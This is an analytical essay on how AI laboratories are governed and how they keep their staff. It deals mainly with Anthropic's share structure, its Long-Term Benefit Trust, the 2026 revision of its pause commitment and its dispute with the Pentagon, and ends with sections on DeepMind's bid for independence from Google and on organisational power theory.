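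A 2026 funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to AskFuzz, which made a hundred-thousandth of the company worth $9.65 million. AskFuzz also cites a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell their shares through preset trading plans after the company went public, to avoid insider trading. Employees would have to schedule their sales in advance, so they could not suddenly sell everything if they lost faith in the leadership.

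**Donations.** AI Coachella Valley (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and that Anthropic has one of the technology industry's most generous programmes for matching staff donations. Amodei confirmed the pledge in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

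The pledge makes it easier for staff to believe that the founders are not mainly after money, but the founders still have a financial interest. A founder with 1% of a $965 billion company would hold $9.65 billion and keep $1.93 billion after giving away 80%. A founder who hopes to fund good works also has an extra reason to want the shares to rise.

Matching employees' donations can retain generous staff more cheaply than raising their pay. Suppose two employees each have $10 million in shares, and the company matches donations dollar for dollar. One wants to keep everything, so a rival could tempt her away by offering slightly more than $10 million. The other keeps $5 million and donates $5 million, which the match turns into $10 million for charity. A rival without a matching programme would have to offer him $15 million to achieve the same result.

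### How many people stay

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers using sources such as public job profiles. In its 2025 report on technology workers, SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI.

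Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is large, but its lead over DeepMind is only two percentage points, or four people in a group of 200 hires. Profiles can also be out of date, and few Anthropic employees had joined more than two years before the report.

More importantly, these figures are weak evidence of why people stayed. Anthropic's shares were rising so fast that staying was often the most profitable choice, even for people with no loyalty to the company. SignalFire's figures also predate Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and its dispute with the Defense Department, the two events of 2026 that put the most strain on the mission.

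### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise mattered to outsiders because it specified when Anthropic would put safety ahead of growth.

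Anthropic dropped its unilateral safety pledge on 24 February 2026. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to a TIME article summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which called security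 against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
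| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe | To match their overall level of safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot make a strong case for safety | Nothing about delay |

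A promise to stop would harm Anthropic most in the last case. The company argues that stopping then would make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Whether the argument works depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose Anthropic and two rivals would each add 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and Anthropic's safety research lowers each rival's contribution to 2. The total is 7 points. If Anthropic pauses and its research stops helping, the total falls to 6, so pausing is safer. But if the rivals also speed up to win its customers and add 4 points each, the total rises to 8.

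Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes people who no longer expect the company to let safety interfere much with business, and who ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. One critic wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent Anthropic from backing out when keeping its promise hurt the company.

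Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to think the policy was a binding promise, but was surprised at how few critics could say exactly who had promised what. He has a good case on the text of the policy. But if employees told outsiders that it was binding, they misunderstood or overstated it, and people may have joined the company on that basis.

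No staff letter or group resignation over the change has become public, and the former employee whose warnings about AI drew attention in 2026 spoke out after leaving. Etzioni's theory implies that the change should have caused more trouble, because leaders who rely on shared values should lose a lot of support when they give up a symbol of those values.

Staff's public silence about the change fits several explanations. They may have found the reasons for it persuasive, especially since the founders had chosen people who thought careful developers should stay at the frontier. They may have been attached to the founders or to the general aim of safe AI rather than to any particular rule. In Cyert and March's terms, a vague goal is easier to keep endorsing than an exact one. Or they may have disliked the change but had too much money in unvested shares to protest.

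Employees also had safer ways to object. In the new policy, Anthropic promises anonymous reporting of possible breaches, protection from retaliation, and quarterly updates to the board. The policy also forbids contract terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy, so it does little for employees who think the policy itself is too weak. Anthropic released three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026.

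The company has since taken the same position on slowing AI research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company in its listing document, but treats the rest of the *Pacing the Frontier* agenda as something the whole industry must do together.

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. Some signatories wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up. The statement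 is evidence that Anthropic had lost trust outside the company, but not that it had lost its employees' trust.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it refused to give in to the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and DW reports that it was then the only AI company cleared for confidential military work. According to *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* (Gioino, 2026), the dispute began after Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

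The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to comply. It threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Futurism reports that Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Pentagon officials publicly questioned his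 character, according to Nolan (2026).

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth little more than 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The wider sanctions were much more dangerous. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

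Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the designations rested on separate laws, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | Blocked the risk label for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | Federal court in San Francisco | Struck down one designation, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
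| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She had already rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind the Pentagon's designation of the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that, in her August ruling, she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

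Appeals judges in Washington accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But in September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. He accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation and cause the operation to fail. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

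When the split first arose in April, MeriTalk reported that it left Anthropic unable to hold Pentagon contracts and contractors unable to use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude elsewhere, as could other federal agencies. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

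### Rivals, investors and cloud partners

Employees of rival companies came to Anthropic's defence before the deadline. In an open letter, some warned that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand", according to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* (2026). They understood that Anthropic's leverage depended on the Pentagon having no substitute. More than 100 Google employees signed a separate petition.

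Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's objections and wanted to help calm the dispute. On the day the deadline expired, he announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified systems. In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon became less dependent on Anthropic within hours. Support from employees at rival companies could not stop those companies' leaders from taking Anthropic's place.

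Support for Anthropic continued in court, where more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief warning that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). Their jobs gave them no Anthropic shares to protect, and they were helping a competitor. Their action is therefore better evidence of shared values than anything Anthropic's own employees could easily have done, although signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

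Investors were more cautious, and The Decoder reports that they were scrambling to de-escalate. Amazon and Google had close ties to Anthropic but also sold to the Pentagon, so a complete ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic would have forced them to choose between the two. In March, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence, which limited the damage without directly defying the Pentagon.

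### Did the fight unite Anthropic's staff?

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that a fight with outsiders can make a group more cohesive. Members become more aware of what they have in common and put aside their quarrels. Coser thought this happens only if the group already agrees on basic matters and its members see the danger as a threat to all of them. Otherwise, the conflict may leave them indifferent or drive them apart. He also thought groups in a long struggle tend to become less tolerant of dissent and may look for new enemies to stay united.

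Anthropic probably met both conditions. It had hired people who shared its aims, and the sanctions threatened everyone's shares as well as the company's principles. The refusal also came in the same week as the policy change, and gave staff who disliked that change a reason to be proud of their employer.

Direct evidence of how employees responded is scarce. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that Amodei had persuaded a generation of sceptical AI researchers to support defence work, even on autonomous weapons. He contrasted this with Project Maven, a Pentagon project that provoked a revolt among Google's employees (TBPN Digest, 2026). If Allen is right, a general dislike of the military among staff did not force Amodei to refuse the Pentagon. But Allen was an outsider arguing that the government should repair its relationship with Amodei,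 and he was describing attitudes formed before the sanctions.

Amodei's own conduct fits Coser's account of enemies better. After OpenAI announced its deal, he wrote to staff that Altman was "undercutting our public support" to make it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. This gave them a familiar opponent alongside the Pentagon, since several founders had left Altman's company years earlier. Someone leaked the message, and Amodei publicly apologised for it. The leak suggests that at least one person with access put something else ahead of the group, though it could have come from an admirer who wanted the accusation made public.

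Showing that the conflict increased cohesion would require comparing resignations, accepted job offers or internal surveys from before and after 27 February. Anthropic has published no such comparison, and even good figures would be hard to interpret. The company's value was rising fast, and three days before the deadline it had dropped its promise to pause, so either of these could have changed morale, as could the conflict itself.

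## Who controls Anthropic's decisions

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders, rather than its wider staff, elect the company's directors. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board. The co-founders choose the rest through a single share that the company created for its stock market listing in November 2026. Investors who bought shares in the listing normally have a deciding vote only when the founders fail to agree.

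### The trust's original design

Anthropic's public benefit status lets its directors weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, describes the remedy as "a different kind of stockholder". The trust would own shares worth almost nothing but carrying the right to elect and remove some directors.

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Two of them, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, knew AI risk well. Matheny ran RAND, and Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other three, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, ran charitable organisations.

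The trust is not fully separate from the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), a paper by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement. Before trustees appoint a new colleague, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

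Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain major steps. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman quotes a rule giving the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares that carry at least half of the votes. By October 2026 the company also had to give notice before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust use the directors it elects to block a step.

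Five days' notice gives the trustees much less power than a veto would, because they would have to persuade their directors to act or replace those directors, and five days is very little time for either. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust could do so only indirectly, because the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the listing document, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

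### A majority that lasted 38 days

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. It would get its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The funding condition applied first, so the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

The trust planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has pieced together what followed. On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the seven-seat board. Kreps resigned on 22 May, and his seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its listing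 document in October.

Anthropic didn't say clearly which four directors it was counting in April. Kreps, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, are three of them. loops infers that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Kingston at first agreed but later decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If Kingston is right, the trust's majority included one of Anthropic's founders.

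The trust has also had vacancies. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and Stein-Perlman complained that year that it had replaced neither. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by late October. Shah, the only one of the original five trustees who remains, is the chair. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. One seat is empty.

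### Five classes of shares

The October filing separates votes from ownership more thoroughly than the usual supervoting arrangement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
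| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic warns investors on the filing's cover that this structure is "novel". The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to a passage Lichtenberg quotes.

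The founders need Class F because they own so little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. According to Lichtenberg, a Public Benefit Fund Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% between them, and would own about 2% if they gave away 80% of their shares as they have pledged. They would still have at least 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic cannot dilute this by issuing more stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company's leaders had not had extra votes before.

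Class F ends once the number of founders in their jointly owned company has been below three, out of the original seven, for 90 days. Anthropic's board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile buyer.

Amazon and Google profit if Anthropic does well, but they can't use their Class N shares to elect a director or pass a resolution. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. This dilutes the existing Class A holders, because the class's total stays at 49.9% of the vote. Like Microsoft at OpenAI in 2023, the two companies have influence mainly as suppliers.

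### Three votes

Suppose Anthropic's seven directors are voting on whether to delay a new model. The trust elected four of them and the founders elected three. The delay passes 4–3 if all four of the trust's directors vote for it, but fails 4–3 if one of them sides with the founders' three. The trust can later remove a director whose vote it disagrees with, but the model may already be on sale by then.

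With Kreps's trust seat vacant, the same disagreement would produce a 3–3 tie. According to loops, the certificate in force in early October 2026 let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei could therefore have released the model. Kreps's resignation thus turned a 4–3 majority for the trust's directors into a win for the other three directors, provided they voted together. One of those three, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, had been elected by investors and might not have sided with the founders.

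A vote on Amodei's own dismissal would be different, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would still keep his job if the vote tied. Anthropic was expected to amend the certificate again before the listing, so the tie-break may have changed.

**No majority among the founders.** Suppose shareholders are voting on a resolution that three founders support and three oppose, while one abstains. Because neither side has a majority of the founders, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the count is as follows.

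| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (49.9% of the vote) | 29.94% | 19.96% |
| Class F (50.1% of the vote) | 30.06% | 20.04% |
| Total | 60% | 40% |

The public has decided the question. If a fourth founder had opposed the resolution, all the Class F votes would have gone against it, and it would have failed even with every Class A vote in favour. So four founders who together own less than 6% of the company can outvote everyone else, including the other three founders.

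Popular AI reads the filing as counting only the continuing founders. On that reading, a majority takes fewer people as founders leave, and two people could control the general vote when three founders are left.

### Ways to overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the powers without the trustees' consent, an arrangement Anthropic called a "failsafe".

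Under the 2024 certificate, shareholders needed 75% of the votes to change its terms on the trust until November 2025, and 85% after that. Alternatively, majorities of the founders' shares and of different investors' shares could together approve a change. Either way, 75% of the directors had to agree. On a board of seven that means six, so two directors loyal to the trust could block the change.

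The 85% threshold excluded non-voting preferred shares, so reaching it could take much less than 85% of the company's total stock. If 40% of the stock had no votes, for example, voting shares equal to 51% of all the stock would be enough.

By October 2026 even this threshold was uncertain. In the updated certificate, loops found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

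Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School regard the failsafe as the best part of the design. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried expects trustees who know that investors can remove them to back down before they go too far. Fried spoke in June, before Anthropic filed the terms of the founders' share. If the failsafe still required 85% and counted votes as the general vote does, outside investors could not reach that threshold alone, because all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes. The founders could reach it if holders of about 70% of the Class A votes joined them. No one could then dismiss the trust without the founders' support, so the trustees would have most reason to avoid offending the founders.

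The filing also gives the company a check on the trust over one board seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

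Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. This gives her a say over the trust's power.

The trust has four seats and the founders have three, so one seat matters a great deal. If the committee and the staff reject the trust's candidate, the trust has only three directors of its choosing until it finds someone they will accept. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. However, 凤凰网 describes a procedure in which they can reject a candidate but cannot propose their own.

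### Weber on personal authority and rules

Anthropic gives its founders special votes because of who they are, and gives trustees theirs because of the office they hold. The German sociologist Max Weber studied how organisations move from personal authority to authority based on office. In *Economy and Society* (1922), published after his death, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept orders as rightful:

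- **Tradition.** Villagers obey a chief because their families have always obeyed his.
- **Charisma.** Followers obey a prophet or a revolutionary because they believe that this particular person has exceptional gifts.
- **Legal rules.** A taxpayer obeys an inspector she has never met because the inspector holds an office and stays within its powers.

Weber did not expect to find these types in pure form, and most real organisations mix them.

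Weber thought charisma was unstable. A leader has to keep proving it through success, and when the leader goes, followers need another reason to obey. Those who have built careers around the leader also want secure positions. Personal authority then turns into a lasting arrangement based on tradition or rules, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

The hardest part is succession, for which he listed several solutions. Followers may look for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama. The leader may name a successor, or the leader's closest followers may choose one. The gift may pass to the leader's children. People may also come to believe that the gift belongs to an office, so that a priest's blessing counts whatever his character.

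The trust looks like an attempt at routinisation. Its written rules give power to whoever holds its five seats, none of which belongs to a founder. The company's leaders chose the first trustees, who were to choose their own successors. This resembles Weber's cases in which a leader or close followers settle the succession.

Class F, by contrast, ties authority to the seven co-founders personally rather than to an office. Anthropic's filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If one of them retires, a capable replacement from outside the group doesn't count towards the three founders needed for the share to remain in force. The legal form makes this personal authority more durable, because the founders can keep their votes even if they stop succeeding and their followers lose faith in them.

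But the founders have less power than a single charismatic leader would. No founder can direct the Class F share alone, and it lapses when enough of them leave, after which the trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. Anthropic has therefore set out how power will pass from the founders to an institution, but has set no date for it. The 2026 changes mainly extend the founders' control for as long as three of them stay, which could be decades.

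The employees' vote fits Weber's theory of how cheering for a leader can turn into voting. He described how followers who once thought they had a duty to recognise a leader may come to believe that their support gives the leader the right to rule. At Anthropic, staff vote on the designated director only when the nominating committee rejects the trust's decision. The founders can thus use their standing with staff to resist the trust, but under the rules described so far, the trustees cannot call a staff vote against the founders.

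Weber distinguishes charismatic from legal authority by why people obey, so share classes can't show which kind exists at Anthropic. A decision by the trust's directors to dismiss Amodei would test this. If staff disliked the decision but accepted it because the board had the right to make it, his authority would have been legal. If they threatened to follow him elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman, it would have been at least partly personal, though their shares would again make their motives hard to judge.

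### Insulation from investors

Anthropic's defenders argue that public shareholders would push it to put growth ahead of safety. The founders, with about 10% of the shares, could lose ordinary votes to fund managers with no commitment to the mission. Public benefit status wouldn't keep safety-minded directors in office if shareholders could replace them.

This is a good argument for the trust, but a weaker one for Class F. The trust already elects four of the seven directors, and ordinary investors have no vote on those seats. Class F adds control over the other three seats and over general matters such as mergers. That may help protect against a takeover, but investors would not have controlled the board even if the founders had left them those three seats.

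Fried and Reiter worry more about the harm that well-meaning guardians can do. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 this board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. The next year, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

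OpenAI's 2023 board is their second case. Two failures are a small sample, and in both the guardians acted against a party that could retaliate. But Anthropic's trust would also face such a party if it opposed the founders. Fried thinks Anthropic's arrangement is better designed than OpenAI's, though he expects having to win the trust's agreement will "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

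### Expertise, independence and secrecy

Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in office at the time of the filing is mainly known for AI safety research. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but knew less about how people might lose control of AI. He noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

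The trustees' main job is to choose directors, so they need to recognise someone who would ask the right questions, even if they cannot test a model themselves. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who have run large companies or managed their finances but are not AI researchers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, says that at least one director appointed by the trust has shown no concern about extreme risks. Narasimhan may still have relevant experience, because as a drug company executive he has had to decide whether the evidence for a product's safety was good enough.

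The trustees are only partly independent of Anthropic. They have no financial stake in the company, and only their fellow trustees decide whether they stay after each one-year term, which gives them some protection from the company. But they depend on the company for much of their information and must consult its leaders about new trustees.

Outsiders have had trouble judging any of this without seeing the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also by Stein-Perlman, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. He was especially worried about a clause that lets the company and some large shareholders enforce the trust's terms. He later reported being told that the clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules. After learning more about Anthropic's shareholders,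 he also tentatively judged the voting thresholds reasonable.

His revised opinion counts in the trust's favour, since he had set out to find its weaknesses. But he reached it in 2024, two years before the founders got their special share. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might commit the trust on how it elects directors.

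### Has the trust ever opposed management?

There is no public case of the trust removing a director or blocking a decision. At least two directors who owed their seats to the trust, Hastings and Kreps, joined the board's unanimous vote in February 2026 to drop the promise to pause. They may have found the company's reasons persuasive or won changes to the policy before the vote.

Anthropic never expected the trust to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the trust would mainly deal with "long-range issues", such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to examine future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them. Both a trust that works as intended and one that is too weak or too friendly to object might therefore do nothing visible for years. Minutes of the trust's meetings, or a record of its advice and whether Anthropic followed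 it, would help outsiders tell which kind of trust it is.

The empty board seat is more revealing because the trust left it unfilled while Anthropic was preparing to give the founders a new source of control. The seat would have given the trust a majority, and it stayed empty from late May until at least late October 2026. A good director can take months to recruit, especially just before a listing. But Delaware law requires a board to approve changes to a company's certificate, so the trust would have had more bargaining power over the founders' share with four directors than with three. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure.

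## Laboratories that answer to a parent company or one owner: DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI answer to parent companies whose founders hold most of the votes, not to a trust or nonprofit. Researchers there cannot expect a board to remove the owner, so their influence depends mainly on how hard they are to replace.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million, according to Smith, a reporter for the technology site Sifted. The founders wanted Google's money and computing power but did not want one corporation to control AGI. They asked for a ban on military use of their technology and for an ethics board to oversee it.

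The Economist's magazine 1843 later reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The article, *DeepMind and Google*, draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed for it. Google never announced who sat on the board. Musk reportedly hosted its first meeting at SpaceX in 2015, a few months before he helped found OpenAI as a competitor.

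The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a structure they had designed to serve the public as well as its owner. They also suggested a nonprofit legal structure. They reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested, according to The Verge's summary of her report.

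According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, the founders also approached outside investors, including Reid Hoffman, who later became an OpenAI director. New money would have made a threat to leave more believable. But DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. A backer with $1 billion could have covered losses of that size for less than two years. Google also owned DeepMind outright, so the founders could not have taken the company with them if they resigned, though they could have recruited their colleagues.

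In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. The founders had asked for a body that could restrain Google. Instead, Fudzilla reported, a new ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Its members included Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. Google DeepMind describes the result as "a single, focused team led by our CEO Demis Hassabis". The merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's main AI research, but it also bound him more closely to the company he had sought independence from.

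### Why some departments have more say

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), asked why some departments of an organisation have more power than others. Earlier research had mostly studied bosses and their subordinates. Hickson and his four co-authors looked at the division of labour instead, and argued that a department's power comes from a combination of three conditions:

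- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department deals with something unpredictable so that others can get on with their work. Merely facing uncertainty gives it no power.
- **Centrality.** Many other departments depend on its work, and the organisation would suffer quickly and badly if that work stopped.
- **Non-substitutability.** Nobody else, inside or outside, could easily do the same job.

A brewery's cleaners are central because they work in every room and production would soon stop without them, but the owner could replace them within days. Its long-range planner may be very hard to replace, but the brewery could run for months without the plans. The engineers who keep the only bottling line running meet all three conditions. Other departments cannot do their work unless the engineers do theirs, which the theory calls control of a strategic contingency.

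The idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that maintenance workers in tobacco factories were surprisingly powerful because breakdowns were the one thing managers could not predict. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that his team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments. The results supported the theory, but the sample was only 28 departments. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990), Saunders questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

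The sociologist Stewart Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory can be criticised, as earlier models were, for neglecting how power works inside organisations. His objection matters for a laboratory with an owner because the theory takes as given which uncertainties are critical and which department handles them, but an owner can decide both.

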